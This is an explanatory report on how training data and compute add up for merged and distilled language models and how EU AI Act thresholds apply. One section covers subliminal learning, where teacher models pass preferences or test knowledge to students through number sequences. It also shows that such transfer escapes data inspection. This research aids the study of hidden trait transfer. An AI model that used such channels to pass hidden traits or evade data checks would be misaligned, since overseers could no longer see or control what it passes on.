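Exact matching is simpler but can miss nearly all the overlap. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compared C4, a web corpus, with the English part of mC4, a later corpus that is about ten times as large and draws on a superset of the same crawl data. If all of C4's documents had gone into the later corpus unchanged, they would make up around 10% of it, but exact matching found only 0.04%. This is probably because the two corpora were cleaned differently, since a single changed character prevents a match.

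Teams also choose different pages from the same crawl. After Alrashed and Orabona removed duplicates, 94% of the documents in one Arabic corpus remained, but only 53% of those in another. (The program keeps the first copy it meets, so these shares partly reflect the order in which it read the corpora.)

All these methods need the text itself, which developers of leading models rarely publish. Without the text, token counts of 15 and 10 trillion show only that two corpora together hold between 15 and 25 trillion distinct tokens. Even this range assumes that both developers split text into tokens in the same way. Alrashed and Orabona avoided differences in tokenization by using one tokenizer for every corpus.

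### What repeated text is worth

Training on the same text again raises the number of tokens processed but not the number of distinct tokens. Its value usually lies somewhere between that of fresh text and nothing. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters and proposed a formula for the amount of fresh data that would be worth as much:

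D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant R* sets how slowly repeats lose their value, and the researchers estimated it at about 15. For 1 trillion distinct tokens and four passes (three repeats), the formula gives

D′ = 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7 trillion

So the 4 trillion tokens processed are equivalent to 3.7 trillion fresh ones. In one experiment, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that made one pass over 178 billion tokens.

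The constant varies between studies. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) found 4.4 for ordinary dense models and about 6.9 for sparse models at 50% sparsity. The choice matters little for a few passes and a great deal for many:

| Passes over 1 trillion tokens | Tokens processed (trillions) | Worth if R* = 15 | Worth if R* = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
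| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16 | 5.4 |

The European Commission gives the extreme example of a model that made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. If the formula applied to it, the 10 trillion tokens processed would be equivalent to less than 1 trillion fresh ones, even with the higher constant.

The formula also can't describe repetition that makes a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen in some runs but expected that developers could prevent it. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty to the predicted loss. In its simplest form, for a model with N parameters, it is

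penalty = P × R × N/U

where P is a constant fitted to experiments. A model twice as large suffers twice the penalty from the same repeats. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, reduced P by about 70%. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that loss began to rise after too many repeats, both in fine-tuning and on general pre-training data.

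Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training runs on repeated data directly with runs on fresh data. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the runs on repeated data that they could compare ended up worse than a single pass over the same text. Loss was also higher when the model went over one part of the corpus several times before moving to the next, even though all the counts were the same. The models in the main experiment had at most 361 million parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for much larger ones.

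Fine-tuning can follow a different pattern. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, when models learn from long written-out reasoning, repeating the examples substantially improves the results. A repeated token therefore has no fixed value relative to a fresh one.

The formula also doesn't cover text that two models each train on once. A count of distinct tokens adds nothing for the second model, yet *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports gains from ensembles and self-distillation without any new data.

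### What a student inherits

Suppose a teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens writes 1 billion tokens for a student, which also trains on 2 trillion tokens of other text. The student's own count is 2.001 trillion, which excludes the teacher's training data. Adding that data gives 17.001 trillion if nothing overlaps. This total is a fair count of the text that could have influenced the student, but it greatly overstates what the student received, because the student learned from the teacher's data only through the 1 billion tokens the teacher wrote.

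Generated text can't contain more information about the world than went into making it. It depends on the teacher, the prompts, any outside checker that decides which answers to keep, and random choices during generation. The random choices add variety but no facts. In information theory this is a case of the data-processing inequality:

I(world; generated text) ≤ I(world; teacher, prompts, checker's verdicts)

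Here I(X; Y) is the amount of information that Y gives about X. A teacher model could rewrite one encyclopedia in a thousand ways, and a program that looks for near-duplicates might count nearly all of the output as distinct text. The output still wouldn't contain any fact that wasn't already in the teacher or the encyclopedia.

Such text can still be useful. A teacher can bring together facts scattered over many pages, or write out the steps of a solution that its training data only implied. A student with limited training may learn more from this text than from the original pages.

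A checker can add information that the teacher doesn't have. *Imprinting* (2026) built a distillation set from 16,364 science and mathematics questions. It checked some of the teachers' answers against official ones and used a model from another family to compare the rest with reference answers. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, so with no more than four answers per question from each teacher, the verdicts on one teacher's answers hold at most about 8 kilobytes. That is far less than the generated text, but it helps where the teacher makes mistakes.

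The student's data may also not reveal what the teacher was trained on. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained a teacher on practice questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and then had it write sequences of numbers. A small student trained only on those numbers improved from 50.0% to 56.3% on the real test. When the teacher hadn't been trained on the practice questions, the student's score fell to 47.4%. The effect was much smaller on a harder science test, and the scores of two larger students from another model family hardly changed on ARC-Challenge. But when such transfer occurs, searching the student's data for test questions won't reveal it.

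### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported a related effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it write number sequences. A student model fine-tuned on the sequences also came to prefer owls, although the data contained no mention of them.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the numbers inside the teacher model in a roughly constant direction, known as a steering vector, which slightly changes the digits it writes. A student trained to imitate those digits learns nearly the same shift. If the student comes from the same base model as the teacher, the shift also makes it favour cats. When the researchers kept the instruction but removed the shift from the teacher, its digits no longer passed on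 the preference.

In this account, subliminal learning depends on how a model represents concepts internally, so a shared ancestor matters here for much the same reason as in weight averaging. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless found some transfer between models without one. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did:

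| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) also found that transfer between model families could grow with the amount of generated data, but was weaker and less stable than transfer within one model.

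Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on fine-tuning with small adapters, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so adapters aren't strictly necessary. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect was sensitive to the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when it had the same system prompt (standing instructions) as in training, but in only 12.9% without one. This suggests that a trait measured under one prompt may barely show in ordinary use.

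Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, where a few hundred samples, each reused many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 samples. Each token came with a list of some 50,000 probabilities from the teacher, so a token count is a poor measure of how much the teacher passed on. But the test involved a single preference in a model of 160 million parameters, and it doesn't show that a few hundred samples could transfer a teacher's general knowledge.

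Traits can also pass through more ordinary training data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes teachers that passed on their value preferences through answers to standard test questions that did not ask for opinions. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new fine-tuning tasks and presents a method for detecting and preventing it. Two students trained on the same generated text can therefore inherit different amounts from it, depending on how closely each is related to the teacher.

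### What the EU's public summary reveals

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For text, a provider ticks one of three sizes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. If two models are both in the middle range, their combined corpora could hold from 1 billion to 20 trillion distinct tokens. Providers must name large public datasets and the main websites they scraped, so a reader can see that two corpora overlap but not by how much.

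The form has a separate section on synthetic data. Providers must say whether they, or someone acting for them, generated data to train the model directly on another model's outputs. They must name any general-purpose models on the market that they used, and link to those models' summaries where available. For other models, including their own unreleased ones, they must provide some information. This includes a general description of the training data, if they know it and if copyright holders and others need it to exercise their rights, or if leaving it out would get around the other disclosure rules.

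The form doesn't require the number of generated tokens or their share of the total. It also exempts the use of AI to clean or enrich data. In the Qwen3 pipeline, this would probably exempt the older models' cleaning of text from PDFs, but not the textbooks they wrote. Providers report public datasets of synthetic text with other public datasets, and the names of the models that wrote the synthetic text may not appear there.

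A company that modifies someone else's model, and so becomes the provider of the new one, reports only the data it used for the modification and names the original. The form allows for several originals, so someone who merges models could list all the parents. Readers can then follow the links from one summary to the next and may find a shared ancestor. If a model learned from number sequences generated by a teacher model, readers would learn more from the teacher's name than from any description of the numbers.

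Often, however, there may be no summary to link to. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't need one until 2 August 2027, and models that never enter that market don't need one at all. Even with a complete set of links, a reader could work out only which models and kinds of source contributed to a student model. The summaries don't give the exact size of any corpus, how much the corpora overlap or how much text each teacher model generated.

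## Do capabilities grow in line with the totals?

Legislators count training compute mainly because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. To test whether this holds for a merged or distilled model, researchers can estimate its effective compute, the amount ordinary training would need to reach the same performance, and compare it with the compute used to make the model and its parents.

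### From loss to effective compute

The Chinchilla study of 2022 predicts a language model's loss L from its parameters N and its training tokens D. With the constants it published, the formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having limited parameters and limited data. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.03 after 1 trillion tokens and 2.00 after 2 trillion.

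Suppose a developer trains two such models on different sets of 1 trillion tokens, then merges them into one model of the same size with a loss of 2.015. A single model would reach that loss when

410.7/D^0.28 = 2.015 − 1.69 − 0.162 = 0.163, so D ≈ 1.4 trillion tokens

The merged model's effective compute is therefore 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.4 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The merged model is better than either parent, each of which took 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, but its effective compute is only 70% of their combined 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The case is hypothetical, and averaging two models without a shared ancestor would normally produce a model far worse than either.

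Small errors in the loss change this estimate a lot, because doubling the data lowers the loss by only 0.03. If the true loss were 2.010 or 2.020 instead of 2.015, the merged model would match a model trained on about 1.6 or 1.25 trillion tokens, respectively.

The constants matter even more. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published ones fit the study's own data badly. The original researchers' fitting program had stopped too early, and they had rounded the results too coarsely. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the formula again, to 217 of the original training runs. With its constants, the predicted losses are 2.107 and 2.095, and a 10-billion-parameter model could never get below 2.063, however much data it had. A measured loss of 2.015 would then correspond to no number of tokens at all. (How one counts parameters seems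 to matter less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the study's main results hold under three different counts.)

If the merged model's loss were halfway between the two new predictions, the model would again be worth about 1.4 trillion tokens. So the method is sound, but its users should train comparison models on the same data instead of taking losses from a published formula.

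Capability can also fail to grow in proportion to compute without any merging or distillation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes two models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. One is a dense model with 32 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture of experts with under 5 billion active parameters, so its pre-training took about a seventh of the compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP against 4 × 10²⁴). The mixture of experts scored 58.6 against the dense model's 62.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 80.8 against 82.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. A merged model that performed like one trained with 70% of its total compute would be a smaller departure from proportionality.

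### Merging fine-tuned models

The gains from the original model soups were modest. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP. The copy that did best on held-out data scored 80.38% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. A model made by averaging the weights of all 72 scored 79.97%, and the greedy soup scored 81.03%. An ensemble of all 72 reached 81.19%, but it has to run 72 models on every image. The copies had all learned the same task, so combining them added little.

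Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, merged models fine-tuned on different tasks. They started from Google's PaLM-2 in four sizes, from 1 to 64 billion parameters, and at each size used both the pre-trained model and a version they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned each of these eight models separately on eight kinds of task, such as summarisation and answering questions, producing 64 specialists. They then carried out 384 merges of two to eight specialists, using four methods.

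Each merged model's score measures its performance on its specialists' own tasks, where 1 means as good as the specialist. For the 8-billion-parameter models without instruction tuning, the score fell from 0.66 with two specialists to 0.39 with eight. With instruction tuning, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Larger models generally lost less, and the choice of merging method hardly mattered for the largest instruction-tuned ones.

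Going from two specialists to eight takes four times as much fine-tuning compute. The merged model covers four times as many tasks but does each a little worse, so whether its capability has grown depends on whether one measures the number of tasks or the performance on each.

Results were more encouraging on tasks that none of the specialists had trained on, where merged models usually beat the base model. Merges of more than six large instruction-tuned specialists also beat a single model trained on all eight kinds of task. If that single model saw about as much data as the specialists combined, merging made better use of the same compute, at least for unfamiliar tasks.

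### Why each extra expert adds less

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the loss changes as more experts go into a merge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters in nine domains, including algebra, chemistry and code, and tested 10,866 merged models. For a base model with N parameters and a merge of k experts, the average loss followed

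L(N, k) = L* + B/N^β + (A/N^γ)/(k + b)

The first two terms are a floor that depends only on the size of the base model. The last term shrinks as experts are added, and b is a small correction.

The researchers also explain why the last term falls roughly as 1/k. Fine-tuning moves each expert's weights away from the base model. Treat these changes as random draws with mean μ and covariance Σ, where Σ describes how much the experts disagree. The average of k changes has the same mean, but its covariance is only Σ/k. If g and H are the slope and curvature of the loss at the base model's weights θ, then the expected loss is approximately

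L(θ) + gᵀμ + ½μᵀHμ + ½Tr(HΣ)/k

Only the last term, the loss caused by the experts' disagreements, depends on k. These disagreements partly cancel when averaged, but adding more experts of the same kind can't reduce the other terms.

If b is zero, going from one expert to two lowers the loss by 1/2 of A/N^γ, and going from nine to ten lowers it by 1/90 of A/N^γ. The tenth expert takes as much compute to train as the second but reduces the loss by only 1/45 as much. In the experiments, five experts gave over 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six gave over 90%. Benchmark scores tended to level off earlier, at around three experts for the Llama models tested.

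The size of the base model mattered more. With all nine experts, the average loss was 0.739 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.430 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Most of a merged model's capability therefore comes from the shared pre-training, which also used most of the compute. This supports counting the base model in full.

Wang and colleagues say that merging performs nearly as well as training one model on all the domains, while using negligible GPU hours. The GPU hours are negligible only for someone who already has the experts. Training nine experts on nine datasets takes about as much compute as training one model on all nine, so including that compute removes most of the apparent saving.

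### When more training makes the merge worse

Wang and colleagues' law holds for experts trained in a fixed way. Other studies varied how long the experts train and found that extra training can harm the merged model.

*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compares experts trained for 256 steps with experts trained for 2,048. On image tasks, longer training raised the experts' average accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0%, but made the merged models about 3% less accurate with three common merging methods. On language tasks, it improved the experts from 78.2% to 81.9%, but made the merged models at least 2.4% worse with every method.

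*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports a much larger drop for plain averages of language models with 4 billion parameters. When the experts trained for 20 times as long, the merged model's mathematics score fell from 64.8% to 20.3%, well below the 61.6% that the base model scored before any fine-tuning. Smaller models deteriorated even faster. With merging methods that discard some of the weight changes, such as TIES and DARE, long training did less harm as the models got larger.

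In these results, compute and capability clearly move in opposite directions. But fine-tuning on this scale would rarely affect whether a model crosses a threshold, because it is a tiny share of the total compute.

The kind of training also affects how much ability a merged model keeps. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) used TIES to merge models that had learned three tasks. The score for following instructions fell by 28.7% after merging when the models had been trained by ordinary fine-tuning on examples, and by between 0.3% and 2.6%, depending on the algorithm, when they had been trained by reinforcement learning. Two merged models with the same total compute and similar parents could therefore keep very different shares of their parents' abilities.

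### Merging checkpoints during pre-training

Averaging checkpoints from a single run can also raise benchmark scores without further training. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* reports that scores on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 31.1 to 36.6 for a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion total parameters and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion.

But converting the whole gain into effective compute would be misleading. The team trained these models at a constant learning rate, which keeps the weights fluctuating around a good solution. Averaging several checkpoints smooths out the fluctuations. Developers usually get the same benefit from annealing, which means lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. When the ByteDance team continued one run both ways, the merged checkpoints were well ahead of the annealed model at first, but the two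 were about equal by the end.

The advantage can also disappear with further training. Models that continued from merged weights started slightly ahead of those that continued from an ordinary checkpoint, but finished at about the same level overall. Merging may therefore add almost no effective compute compared with an ordinary run that has been finished properly.

Averaging still saves compute, because a developer can use it to find out how good a model would be after annealing without a separate annealing run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes using averaging this way during a run of 25 trillion tokens. The gap between merged and ordinary checkpoints also narrowed in that run once the learning rate fell, but Nvidia still chose a merged checkpoint as its final base model. *K2-Horizon* reports replacing annealing at the end of pre-training with averaging in all but the smallest of its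 six models.

### Merged models in commercial use

*Command A* (2025) describes a commercial model of 111 billion parameters, which Cohere built in two rounds of merging. Cohere fine-tuned six experts from the same starting model, one each for code, safety, mathematics, several languages, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts. It averaged them, trained six new experts from the result with reinforcement learning and related methods, and averaged those.

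The merged model scored on average 1.8% below the experts, and most of its scores were within 2.5% of the best expert's. The drop was largest in code. A little further fine-tuning brought many scores up to the experts' level or above. At this size, even large changes to an expert's share of the average changed results in its domain by only 2 to 3%.

To get this result, Cohere kept its experts compatible by adding some data from other domains to each one's training, rather than making each as strong as possible. It found that the experts with the best reasoning scores sometimes made the merged model worse. Cohere concludes that consistency between experts matters more than how good each one is. This agrees with the experiments on overtraining and means that adding up the experts' abilities would be as unreliable as adding up their compute.

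These figures show how much of the experts' ability one set of weights can hold, but not the merged model's effective compute. Estimating that would require comparing the merged model with a single model trained on all the experts' data.

*K2-Horizon* gives a more recent example. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. The developers trained five experts by reinforcement learning and merged them in a few minutes. The merged model kept most of each expert's gains, and the developers then fine-tuned it on 330 billion tokens.

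The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 37.8% before reinforcement learning to 70.2% at the final release. The gain came over three steps, so merging can't account for all of it. One common fault, repeatedly sending interrupt commands, was no rarer after reinforcement learning and disappeared only during fine-tuning, the last step. The fine-tuning data came mostly from two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, so distillation also contributed. Fine-tuning took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of the pre-training compute, not counting the compute used by those two models.

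### When distillation beats ordinary training

For distillation, the most careful measurements come from Busbridge and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, with students learning to match the teacher's probabilities. Their formula for the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

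L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size, and D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from. L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments.

Like the Chinchilla formula, the last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more data, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The middle part depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student could have reached alone. As the teacher improves, L_T falls, but the multiplier in front of the last bracket grows because the teacher becomes harder to imitate. Beyond some point the second effect outweighs the first, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Because of this effect, known as the capacity gap, the worse student can have the higher total under full crediting.

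The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses. However, with positive constants it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, and some students in the experiments did better than their teachers.

Distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, and never when the budget included the teacher's training. Ordinary training took more compute to catch up when the student was larger.

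These results imply that, in the range where distillation helps, a student's effective compute is more than its own training compute but less than the full total including its teacher's compute. For the earlier example of a 30-billion-parameter student whose teacher scores every token, these limits would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ and 2.98 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming the results hold and distillation still helps at that scale. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls between them, so neither total is enough to tell whether such a student is as capable as an ordinary model trained with that much compute.

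Busbridge and colleagues also calculated how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between training the teacher, running it and training the student. For students of more than about 10 billion parameters and budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, the best division was roughly equal. A rule that counted only the student's own training would then miss about two thirds of the compute.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

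The largest reported gains from distillation are in reasoning, where the usual alternative is to train the student by reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen3 team made a similar comparison on its own 8-billion-parameter model, starting both versions from a checkpoint already trained on text generated by larger models.

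| Student | Method | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | not stated |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 62.1 | not stated |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Qwen3-8B | On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

(AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students.)

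Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning in every comparison in the table, and for Qwen3-8B it took a tenth of the GPU hours. It also seems to have taught the smaller Qwen model something new. The share of AIME 2024 problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation and didn't change with reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning added very little to the 32-billion-parameter student's own compute total, yet the student scored 25 points higher on AIME than the copy trained by reinforcement learning. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass over them took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 0.02% of the student's pre-training compute, assuming it was trained on the same 18 trillion tokens as the 72-billion-parameter version.

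Neither comparison includes the teacher's training. Distillation passes on an ability with little compute once another model has it. Guo and colleagues say that going beyond the present limits of AI may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### Which gains survive the teacher's cost

A developer can spread the teacher's training compute over several students. In the Qwen3 comparison, distillation saved about 16,000 GPU hours for one student. If a developer trained a teacher only for distillation and that took 50,000 GPU hours, it would need four such students to save compute overall.

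Distillation might offset the compute used to train the teacher sooner if the teacher is small. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested pairs in which the teacher was the weaker model. The student's best score exceeded the teacher's in every such pair they observed. A developer could therefore run the compute-intensive reinforcement learning on a small model and distill the result into a large one.

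Suppose reinforcement learning needs 10 billion tokens and takes 10 operations per parameter per token, as estimated earlier. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that is 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training a 4-billion-parameter teacher instead takes 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and distilling it into the large model over 1 billion tokens adds about 2.6 × 10²⁰. Together, these two steps take about a fifth of the compute needed to train the large model directly with reinforcement learning. Pre-training both models adds more compute, unless they already exist. These amounts are invented, and the saving is real only if the large model ends up as good as it would have been with its own reinforcement learning.

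Bao and colleagues also found that using a larger teacher raised the student's best score only until the teacher was about the student's size. Among teachers with equal scores, smaller ones taught better. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) likewise reports that, of two teachers with similar accuracy, the one its developers had trained to give shorter answers produced weaker students. Busbridge and colleagues found that only the teacher's loss matters in pre-training, but for reasoning, the teacher's score is not all that matters. Neither the teacher's compute nor its test results reliably predicts what a student will gain.

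The same paper compares the compute used in each training step. On-policy distillation replaces the reference model's forward pass with the teacher's, so a larger teacher increases the compute per token. In the experiments, however, students quickly learned the teacher's more concise reasoning, and their shorter answers could save more compute than the larger teacher added.

For merged models, the nearest equivalent is a comparison with a single model trained on all the data, counting all the experts' training. The best evidence that a gain remains in this comparison is Yadav and colleagues' result on unfamiliar tasks. DiLoCo's small advantage over larger batches at equal compute, described earlier, is weaker evidence of the same kind.

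### What the experiments leave open

All these controlled experiments used less compute than leading commercial models probably do. Training Busbridge and colleagues' largest model on their largest amount of data would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP, so their advice for budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP extrapolates by a factor of at least 250. Wang and colleagues merged models of up to 72 billion parameters. Pre-training the largest took roughly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but fine-tuning the experts took only a tiny fraction of that. They didn't test merging parents that had each received a large share of their training separately, which is the case where adding up the parents' compute would most affect whether a model crosses a threshold.

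The comparisons of merged and distilled models with their parents also provide almost no evidence about dangerous capabilities. They measure prediction loss, or scores in mathematics, science, programming and everyday language tasks. Cohere tracked safety when it merged the experts for *Command A*, but its tests measure whether the model avoids harmful answers and needless refusals, not how much it could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

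Average scores are a poor substitute for tests of dangerous capabilities. A harmful project may need several skills at once, and a merged model could combine one parent's skill in chemistry with another's ability to plan and use software, even if it were slightly worse than each parent at that parent's speciality. The gains that Yadav and colleagues found on unfamiliar tasks make this possibility worth testing. Distillation could have the opposite result if a student copies its teacher's mathematics well but sees few examples of anything dangerous. To check, researchers would have to give the same tests of dangerous capabilities to the parents, the merged or distilled model, and an ordinary model trained with the same total compute.

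## What does European Union law count?

The European Union's legal test for the most powerful models is also based on capability, with training compute used as a proxy. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under the same article, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

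The model's provider, meaning whoever develops it and places it on the EU market under their own name, must then also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. Because companies allocate compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts.

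A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced models, for instance by citing benchmark results. This should be easy if the model is a useless average of two unrelated models. But the provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

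Under recital 111, the "cumulative" total covers computation meant to make a model more capable before its deployment. The recital mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but not merging or training a teacher model. The Commission addresses both in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

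### Two counts for two purposes

The Commission defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For deciding whether a model has systemic risk, and for models that do, it is the cumulative amount, which is broader.

The narrower count matters for the Commission's other threshold. A model is likely to be a general-purpose AI model if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, and a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

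One model can therefore have two correct totals. In the earlier example, a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, all scored by a 400-billion-parameter teacher. Updating the student's parameters takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the cumulative total is 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the teacher's scoring counts.

The narrower definition could decide whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to a small student. Training a student with 3 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is under the 10²³ threshold. If the same teacher scored every token, it would use another 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 40 times as much, but the narrower definition apparently excludes all of that.

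### What the cumulative count includes

As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of both counted and exempt compute, and says it may change the list of exemptions as technology develops.

| Compute used for | Counts toward 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
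| Training weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations that don't improve the model | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

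In the Commission's example of discarded data, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 samples counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10.

The exemption for public data is harder to justify. The Commission's reason, that such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, makes sense for a developer who collects web pages and can't know which ones a model wrote. But a developer who generated the text knows where it came from, and on a literal reading could lower its model's total by publishing it. In the earlier example where the teacher writes 1 trillion tokens for the student, publishing them would remove 8 × 10²³ FLOP from the student's total. The guidelines don't specify whether the data has to be public before training begins.

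Providers can use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. A provider whose true total is between 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore honestly arrive at an estimate on either side of the threshold. Providers can't choose the lower end of their range, because the estimate has to reflect their best judgement. But the duty to notify depends on the estimate, so a provider whose best estimate is 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't have to notify yet, even though the true figure could be as high as 1.27 × 10²⁵. It does have to keep monitoring its compute for as long as it develops the model.

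### Applying the rules to a merged model

Under the guidelines, the compute used to train weights clearly still counts after the weights are merged. But the guidelines don't specify how to count it when the parent models share an ancestor. For the earlier merge of ten fine-tunes, the total is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the shared base model counts once and 6.1 × 10²⁵ if it counts once per parent. The second figure is almost nine times the first, a difference far larger than the error margin allows.

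The better reading is that the base model's compute counts once, because Article 51 refers to the amount of computation used for training, and the base model's developer used that amount only once. The Commission could remove the doubt with one sentence stating that each training run counts once.

The guidelines also set no minimum contribution for weights, so they don't settle cases like Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which took a small component from a larger model. One could read the rule on pre-existing weights as covering only the compute that trained the component. But Nvidia trained the component as part of the larger model, so there is no obvious way to separate its compute from the rest.

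### Applying the rules to a distilled model

The 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the 400-billion-parameter teacher is exempt from the student's compute total. The exemption doesn't cover the compute used to run the teacher.

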